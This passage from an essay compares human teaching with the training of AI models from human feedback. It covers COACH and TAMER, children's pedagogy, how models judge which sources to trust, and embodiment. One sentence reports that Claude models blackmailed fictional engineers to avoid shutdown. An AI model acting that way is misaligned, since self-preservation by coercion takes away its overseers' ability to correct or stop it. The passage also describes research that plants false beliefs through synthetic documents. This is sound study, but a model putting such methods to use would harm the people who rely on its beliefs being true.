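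People also interpret punishment as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message.

The endless loop is unlikely in ordinary RLHF, because the reward model scores a finished answer once. It becomes possible if a developer scores each turn of a conversation and trains the model to maximise the total. If a helpful turn scores 0.5 and a complete answer scores 1, a model that spreads its help over six turns scores 3.

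### Standards that move with the learner

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge an action by itself or against what the learner usually does. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. The table shows the average feedback for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

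| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback |
|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Alright: took the safe, slow route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the same step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. A method that assumes each action has one fixed value would treat these responses as contradictory, even if every participant was careful.

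The researchers model such feedback with the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following that policy from the start. Suppose the forbidden route has a value of 0, the slow route 6 and the shortest route 10. The advantage of the slow route is then about +6 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −4 for the good dog.

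The advantage function fits the change from reward to punishment but not the middle row of the table. The alright dog behaved as it always had, so its feedback should have been close to zero. People gave it −18.3, perhaps to punish its lack of progress. The advantage function is therefore only a rough description of how people teach.

#### A method that expects standards to move

The researchers' method, COACH, uses feedback $f$ to adjust the policy's weights $\theta$ directly:

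$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged. A trainer can therefore stop praising a behaviour once the learner has mastered it.

TAMER can unlearn a behavior when the trainer's praise for it becomes milder. Suppose many quick rewards have raised its estimate of the reward for staying still to 10, while its estimate for moving forward is 4. If the trainer now gives a single +1 for staying still, TAMER lowers that estimate towards 1. Once the estimate falls below 4, the robot starts moving. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this failure on a real robot. With COACH, the same +1 made staying still more likely.

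The robot learned all five test behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned three and tended to forget earlier lessons. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the trial doesn't show how well untrained people would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later combined COACH with deep neural networks.

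Training language models on comparisons avoids some of this problem, because a rater who has become stricter can still prefer the same answer. But if a developer pools scores of individual answers from before and after a model improved, later answers may score lower than equally good earlier ones because the raters' expectations rose.

### How rating chatbot answers differs

Sophie's players watched one learner from its first mistakes to a finished cake and could see which of their signals had an effect. InstructGPT's raters ranked finished answers, and training came later. With that delay, a rater who misunderstands how a developer will use their choices may never find out.

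A rater may also want to encourage a promising approach. Suppose one answer uses the right method but makes an arithmetic mistake, while the other reaches the right result by faulty reasoning. A teacher might praise the first and explain the mistake. If a rater picks the first to encourage its method, the reward model learns only that it was the better answer.

Raters can rarely explain a choice or show the model what to do instead, and a deadline leaves them even less time. Even when raters explain their scores, as on OpenAI's Project Lily, the developer may not train on the explanations. Anthropic's experiments with reasons suggest that such explanations could be valuable.

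### What other kinds of feedback add

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, including robot walking and motorway driving. No people gave feedback. The researchers generated it from each task's true reward and from programs that had already learned the task well.

| Feedback | What the simulated teacher gives | What it adds |
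|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour | How good the behaviour is on a common scale |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches | Their order, without needing a common scale |
| Demonstration | An example of expert behaviour | Good actions the learner may never have tried |
| Correction | A better version of a particular attempt | What to change in that attempt |
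| Description | The average value of a group of similar situations and actions | A judgement that covers many cases at once |
| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such groups | The order of two general cases |

With error-free feedback, every type of feedback could train a capable program in at least some tasks, and comparisons were not consistently the best. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked better for a simulated swimmer. When the researchers added random errors to the feedback, performance fell least with descriptions and more with ratings and comparisons.

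These results probably overstate how well descriptions work. A person would find it hard to state the average value of a group of robot movements, and Metz and colleagues accept that such feedback is difficult to collect. They also had to scale the errors differently for each type of feedback, so the ranking partly depends on those choices.

The comparison also does not account for people's time. Each type of feedback had about 10,000 items, but a person would need far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 comparisons. Knox and Stone point out that some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, are too difficult for most trainers to demonstrate.

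Combining all six types of feedback did not reliably improve results. Averaging their reward models matched the best single type for one simulated runner, but did no better than the average single type for a walking robot.

A reward model's accuracy also did not reliably predict how well the trained program behaved. In one task, the model's scores closely tracked the true reward, but the program performed poorly. In another, they tracked it less closely, but the program came close to expert performance. A developer who compares types of feedback only by how well a reward model predicts held-out judgements could therefore choose the wrong type.

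### From virtual dogs to chatbots

The people in these experiments knew they had to teach the dog to reach the house. A person who rewarded a loop still had that goal, but their feedback could mislead the learner. Chatbot raters, however, often disagree about the goal itself. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about conflicts of values, but they show that feedback can mislead a learner even when everyone agrees on the goal.

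The studies were also small, and none tested people who rate language-model answers. The specific failures may not carry over to that setting, because they depend on the algorithm and the task. People's habits behind these failures are more likely to carry over, because they appeared with different learners and reward scales. These habits probably matter most for thumbs-up ratings, since a user in a long conversation is following a single learner, much as Sophie's players were. The user might press the button to thank the chatbot, encourage it or ask for more of the same, but the developer records the press as a judgement of quality.

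The dog experiment could be adapted to chatbots fairly easily. Researchers could show one group of raters poor answers, another average answers and a third excellent answers, all supposedly from the same model, and then ask all three groups to score the same new answer from that model. If the scores differed as they did for the dogs, developers would need to record what each rater had seen before alongside each score. Repeating the test with pairs of answers would show how much of the effect comparisons remove.

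## Comparisons with children and human culture, and the missing body

The dogs and robots in those experiments learned by rules that researchers had written, but children bring their own habits to learning. They consider why an adult is showing them something and whether that adult is usually right. People often describe training language models as teaching, but the comparison holds much better for some of these habits than for others.

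### Reading a teacher's intention

Csibra and Gergely argue in *Natural pedagogy* (2009) that human communication is adapted for passing on general knowledge, including knowledge that a learner could hardly work out by watching. They propose that infants notice signals that someone is addressing them, expect these signals to refer to something, and tend to assume that what follows applies to a whole kind of thing. If an adult catches a child's eye and then twists the cap off a bottle, the child learns how such bottles open, not just how this one does. In *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*, Jacob traces the theory's idea of a communicative signal to earlier work by Sperber and Wilson.

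Olivier Morin and Marion Vorms questioned some of the theory's basic assumptions. Gergely replied in *Pedagogy Week* that evolution favoured the tendency to generalise because it lets infants learn about abstract kinds and conventions from knowledgeable adults. That would explain why the tendency is useful, but only experiments can show whether infants have it.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, offer a different account, in which learners reason about how a teacher chooses evidence. If $h$ is a possible fact about the world and $d$ is what the teacher demonstrates, then

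$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P_{\text{learner}}(h), \qquad P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)$$

The second expression means that a helpful teacher picks the demonstration most likely to lead the learner to the truth. Suppose a toy has either one function or two, and a child considers both equally likely. A stranger who sets off a squeaker by accident gives the child no information about a second function. If the toy had two functions, a teacher who knows the toy would show both, say, 90% of the time. If this teacher shows only the squeaker, the chance that the toy does nothing else rises from 50% to about 91%.

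To test this, they gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a music pad and a mirror. Some children saw an adult announce how the toy worked and demonstrate the squeaker. For others, the adult gave the same lesson but broke off to attend to something else, or seemed to find the squeaker by accident, or demonstrated nothing.

| What the child saw | Play time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
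|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because it contained the same teaching signals as the complete one. Children who saw it explored more, so the signals alone can't explain the narrowing. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching someone teach an adult, who might need a different lesson. These results don't refute natural pedagogy, which mainly claims that children generalise from what they are taught.

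Demonstrations also narrow a language model, but through a different mechanism. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the demonstrated answer lowers that of others, including equally good ones. This happens whether the contractor rejected the alternatives or ran out of time before thinking of any. The open models in *The One-Word Census* became more uniform mainly during training on demonstrations.

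A model can respond to a teacher's purpose when the text reveals it. Training a model on insecure code affected its general conduct much less when the users in the training examples had asked for the code for a class. But most demonstrations come without a stated purpose. Developers could adapt the toy experiment by training two models on the same demonstrations, labelled for one model as one of several good answers and for the other as the only good answer, then comparing how varied the models' answers are. Until someone does this, the known similarity to children is mostly in the result rather than in the process that produces it.

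### Choosing whom to trust

Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, tested 119 preschoolers in three experiments. In the first, children heard one person name things correctly and another name them wrongly. The two then gave conflicting names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds asked the accurate person and accepted their answer, but three-year-olds showed no preference. Both ages preferred a knowledgeable speaker to one who admitted ignorance.

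Three-year-olds may struggle to keep track of which informant is right because they have difficulty understanding that someone can hold a false belief, an explanation that Pasquini et al. (2007) attribute to Koenig and Harris. But the procedure also mattered. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) describes how Pasquini and colleagues kept the two informants in fixed places, repeated their answers and gave children four examples of each one's accuracy. With these changes, three-year-olds could also keep track of who was right.

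#### Sources in the training text

The closest experiment with language models is in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of their names with meaningless aliases. They then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about the aliases and on separate statements of whom each alias stood for. Each statement carried one of two random strings of letters to mark its source. Statements with one string always fitted the answers to the questions, so if an alias was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen, while statements with the other string never fitted.

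In a second stage, the model was trained on new aliases defined by both sources, with no questions that could show which definitions were right. It still learned more from the source that had been reliable. The strings marking the sources had no meaning beforehand, so the model must have learned the difference from each source's record. The researchers suggest that the first stage changed the model so that learning a statement from the reliable source also improved its answers to related questions. They measured some alignment between the two kinds of update, but consider the explanation incomplete.

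The effect was small, appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters, and depended on the order of words in the statements. The data were also artificial. On one direct test, the model even learned more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one. In a variation where the reliable source was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on that source's false statements than on the other source's true ones.

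Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used more realistic documents in *Believe It or Not* and got a less encouraging result. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the training's effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

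A notice at the top of every document said that it was synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood. It made the model less likely to accept blatantly false claims, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could recognise from the notice that the documents were false. Only training it to pretend, in conversations where an instruction said the facts were false, fully prevented it from repeating the claims later.

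The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each source a track record that the model could learn from, whereas the training documents in the second study contained no such record for the famous institutions. Those documents also all supported the same claim, so the model, unlike the children, never had to choose between conflicting sources.

Developers can label sources deliberately. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model that saw each page's web address or a detailed quality score before the text needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. This faster learning does not show that the model trusts reliable sources more. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a special marker improved memory for useful biographies, and reports their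 view that such markers help models recognise good sources. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" in that experiment depended on how often a subject came up, not on accuracy.

Models can also learn a source's reputation from what people write about it. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that vision-language models' judgments of news outlets' credibility correlate with an outside rating. The paper covers eight outlets, mostly English-language, and describes the rating as contested.

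#### Sources in the prompt

Models are better at tracking reliability when they are given the evidence directly. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of two villagers' weekly forecasts of a river's level. One villager had been right in 18 of 20 forecasts and the other in 10 of 20. When asked whom they would consult, the models chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time. They also rated a new river forecast 16 to 41 points more likely on a 100-point scale when that villager made it.

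Children limit their trust by subject, and so did these models. Five of the six gave claims about hidden natural causes, such as goat pens causing a fever, 18 to 30 points more credence when they came from the better forecaster. For claims that spirits had caused the same events, the difference was at most 6 points. The models already considered the spiritual claims very unlikely, so a poor source could do little to lower their credence. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as residents of a village where people accept that spirits exist. The gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of the five.

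Small models can be far less discriminating. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and attributed it to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. The three models, each with about 2 or 3 billion parameters, moved towards the suggestion in every case, and one model's written reasoning included the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The professor had the most influence, and the friend had about as much as the dog.

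Two of the models also moved towards suggestions from a predictor described as having 25% accuracy or none. On a question with four options, if a source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its suggestion should change the log-odds of that option by

$$\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero at 25%, which is no better than guessing, and −1.1 at 10%. If a source is always wrong, whatever it suggests should be ruled out. The models did respond correctly when told outright that an option was not the answer.

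Reward training could produce this credulity. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model to follow suggestions and rewarded it equally whether the source was informative or not. The model came to favour even the uninformative source's suggestions. They couldn't test whether this had happened in the three released models, because they lacked copies from earlier stages of training.

In ordinary RLHF, a model has no comparable chance to learn which raters deserve trust, because the reward model isn't given information about who made each choice. In judging whom to trust, models resemble children when reading a prompt and, to a small degree, in artificial training experiments, but in ordinary preference training the developer chooses the teachers.

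### Copying too much

Children often reproduce every step of a demonstration, including steps that have no effect on the result. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and adults do it too. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) explains that over-imitation can help people pass on complicated skills accurately, but can also preserve steps that nobody understands. But the paper also cites experiments in which children left out apparent mistakes, failed attempts and ineffective actions, which suggests that they consider what the demonstrator was trying to do.

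A language model learns incidental features in a similar way, such as the bias toward bulleted lists in preference data. Training on demonstrations rewards the model for predicting each word, whether or not the word contributes to the answer. If 30% of otherwise similar demonstrations open with a compliment, a model that fits them well will open with one about 30% of the time.

Preference training differs from children's imitation because it can take a habit beyond anything people demonstrated, as with sycophancy. A reward for playful answers led a model to mention goblins even to users who had never chosen the playful setting, whereas a child who copies an unnecessary tap on a box doesn't normally go on to tap every box in the house.

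Children can also discover that a step is unnecessary by leaving it out. A developer could give a model a similar chance by training it on programs that all include a pointless step, then rewarding it only for programs that run correctly and quickly. If the model dropped the step, practice would have corrected a habit it learned by copying. Habits learned from raters' tastes usually can't be tested this way, because the same tastes determine the score.

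### Passing on culture or finding things out

Yiu and colleagues compare language models with writing, print and libraries, which they call cultural technologies because they help people use what others already know. They argue that it is a mistake to debate how intelligent the models are as individuals. They distinguish copying knowledge faithfully from seeking the truth, which means building a picture of the world, acting on it and revising it when it fails. They suggest RLHF may be another way of transmitting culture.

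Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number, and a model condenses a huge body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the raters who judged the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues argue that these models have no conception of truth, and that making them larger won't change this. They accept that some robots try to find things out for themselves, but consider them far from human abilities. Two of them repeat the argument in a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*.

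#### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested the distinction with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a round-bottomed teapot, an irrelevant stove and a ruler, which people associate with compasses. One question was which object went best with a compass, and the other was which could be used in its place. The participants were 42 children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults. Five language models answered the same questions in text, with the options in every possible order.

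| | Chose the associated object | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The models did better at association than at finding a new use, while adults did the reverse. Text-davinci-003 scored 9%, where random choice would give 33%, so it systematically chose the wrong object. But GPT-4 scored only 9 points below the children, and given the paper's standard errors, that gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The children also watched animations, although Yiu and colleagues report that other children managed with text alone.

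A second task used no familiar objects. A machine lit up when children placed certain blocks or combinations of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting. Language models, including ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, received a written record of what the children had tried and what had happened, but did not find the general rule. The models could not choose their own experiments. Some models also cited the researchers' earlier articles about the machine, so even their correct answers could have come from memory.

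#### How well the view has aged

These models are now several generations old, and the claim that language models are not innovators has held up poorly. AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, and they could not have copied those proofs from existing text. This is consistent with the distinction between transmission and truth-seeking, because Yiu and colleagues already accepted that systems trained by acting and seeing the results come closer to truth-seeking, and a program that checks proofs provides such results. Their account fits pretraining and RLHF better than training on rewards that a program can check.

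The claim that models have no conception of truth also needs qualification. Slocum and colleagues examined models' internal activity after training on documents that supported false claims. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, still looked different from genuine knowledge, so models represent some difference between what is true and what their training documents assert. But plausible false claims often looked much like genuine knowledge. The difference may reflect how well a claim fits the rest of the training data, which is a useful guide to truth but depends on what people wrote.

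### What a body might add

Critics of language models often say that real learning requires a body. They may mean that understanding words requires sensory experience, that a learner must be able to test what it is told, or that only a creature with something to lose can have values. These claims are independent, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

#### Words and the senses

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their replies. When one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

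A present-day model could answer, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. Whether it would understand the answer depends partly on what "understand" means, but researchers can measure how closely a model's concepts match people's. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of the same words. The match was good for features such as emotional tone, weaker for the senses and weakest for bodily movement. Text therefore carries much, but not all, of what people mean. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features.

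A model with human-like concepts also need not have learned them the way humans do. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, point out that children learn language through several senses and in conversation, while models need vastly more text. Even *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, which considers models as possible accounts of how adults understand language, says that children do not learn this way.

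In human feedback, the model's lack of a body matters most when an answer concerns the senses. A rater who has kneaded dough can tell that a description of its texture is wrong, but the preference data will record only that the rater preferred another answer. Bodily experience helps the rater much less on a legal question.

#### Finding the teacher wrong

A child who has learned only about a toy's squeaker can still press the hidden button and discover the light. A model learning from preference data can't make a similar discovery. If raters favour a false medical claim, nothing in training reveals the mistake.

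Thinking longer is a poor substitute for testing beliefs against the world, because the model is checking one belief against others that came from the same kind of source. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model scrutinise false claims it had learned, in some tests for 30 steps. It switched between the true and false versions during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, and on the more plausible claims most of those switches were from true to false. Arguments from a second model also usually failed to dislodge such claims.

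Checkable rewards help when the check is independent of the teacher. Running a program shows whether it works, even if every demonstration was faulty. Comparing a mathematical answer with a stored solution is less independent, because the check only repeats a teacher's judgement. If the stored solution is wrong, the check will penalise a correct answer.

Acting and testing don't require a physical body. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated world where an expert knew the correct order in which to visit a set of goals. The agents learned to follow the expert and could repeat the route after the expert left. They were rewarded for reaching the goals correctly, not for resembling the expert, so copying helped only when it led them to the right goals. This resembles social learning more than RLHF does, because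 the reward in RLHF is a prediction of the teacher's approval.

There is good evidence that a learner benefits from consequences its teacher doesn't control. A simulation, a compiler or a proof checker can provide such consequences for some tasks, but none of them can determine whether a message of condolence was kind.

#### Something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose building robots that must keep their own internal condition within safe limits, as living things do. Soft, easily damaged bodies would make the world matter to them. On this view, values come from needs, and a system that can't be harmed can only repeat what others say about harm.

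Nobody has tested this by training two systems that differ only in whether they have needs on the same human feedback. Models without needs do acquire lasting tendencies from text, including better conduct in situations unlike their training examples. Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, although they had no body to protect, so behaviour that looks like self-preservation isn't evidence that a system has anything at stake. A supporter of Man and Damasio could accept all this and still say that these tendencies are not values. No behavioural test settles that disagreement, so the claim is a philosophical argument for now.

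Vulnerability might not produce the values people want, either. Everyone has needs, and people still disagree about what is right. A machine that had to protect itself might learn to care about its own safety before anyone else's.

#### A body added after training

Language models can already direct robots. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system in which a language model scored how useful each of a robot's existing skills would be for a request. A second learned model scored how likely each skill was to work in the robot's current surroundings, and the robot performed the skill with the best combined score.

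Connecting a finished model to a robot lets it act and see what happens. If it has learned that a cup is light and the robot fails to lift it, the model can correct its plan. But its weights, and what it learned from text and raters, stay the same unless the developer trains it further on that experience. It may make the same mistake in the next attempt unless someone gives it a record of the first.

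Further training on the robot's experience could change more. It might bring the model's concepts of weight and movement closer to people's, and it would give the model evidence against some of what it had read. Researchers could measure the first effect by repeating the word ratings before and after such training. The experience would not correct a learned tendency to flatter users, because what the model says to a user doesn't affect physical events such as a cup falling. Nor would it give the model needs of its own, because the robot's owner, not the model, bears the loss when the robot breaks.
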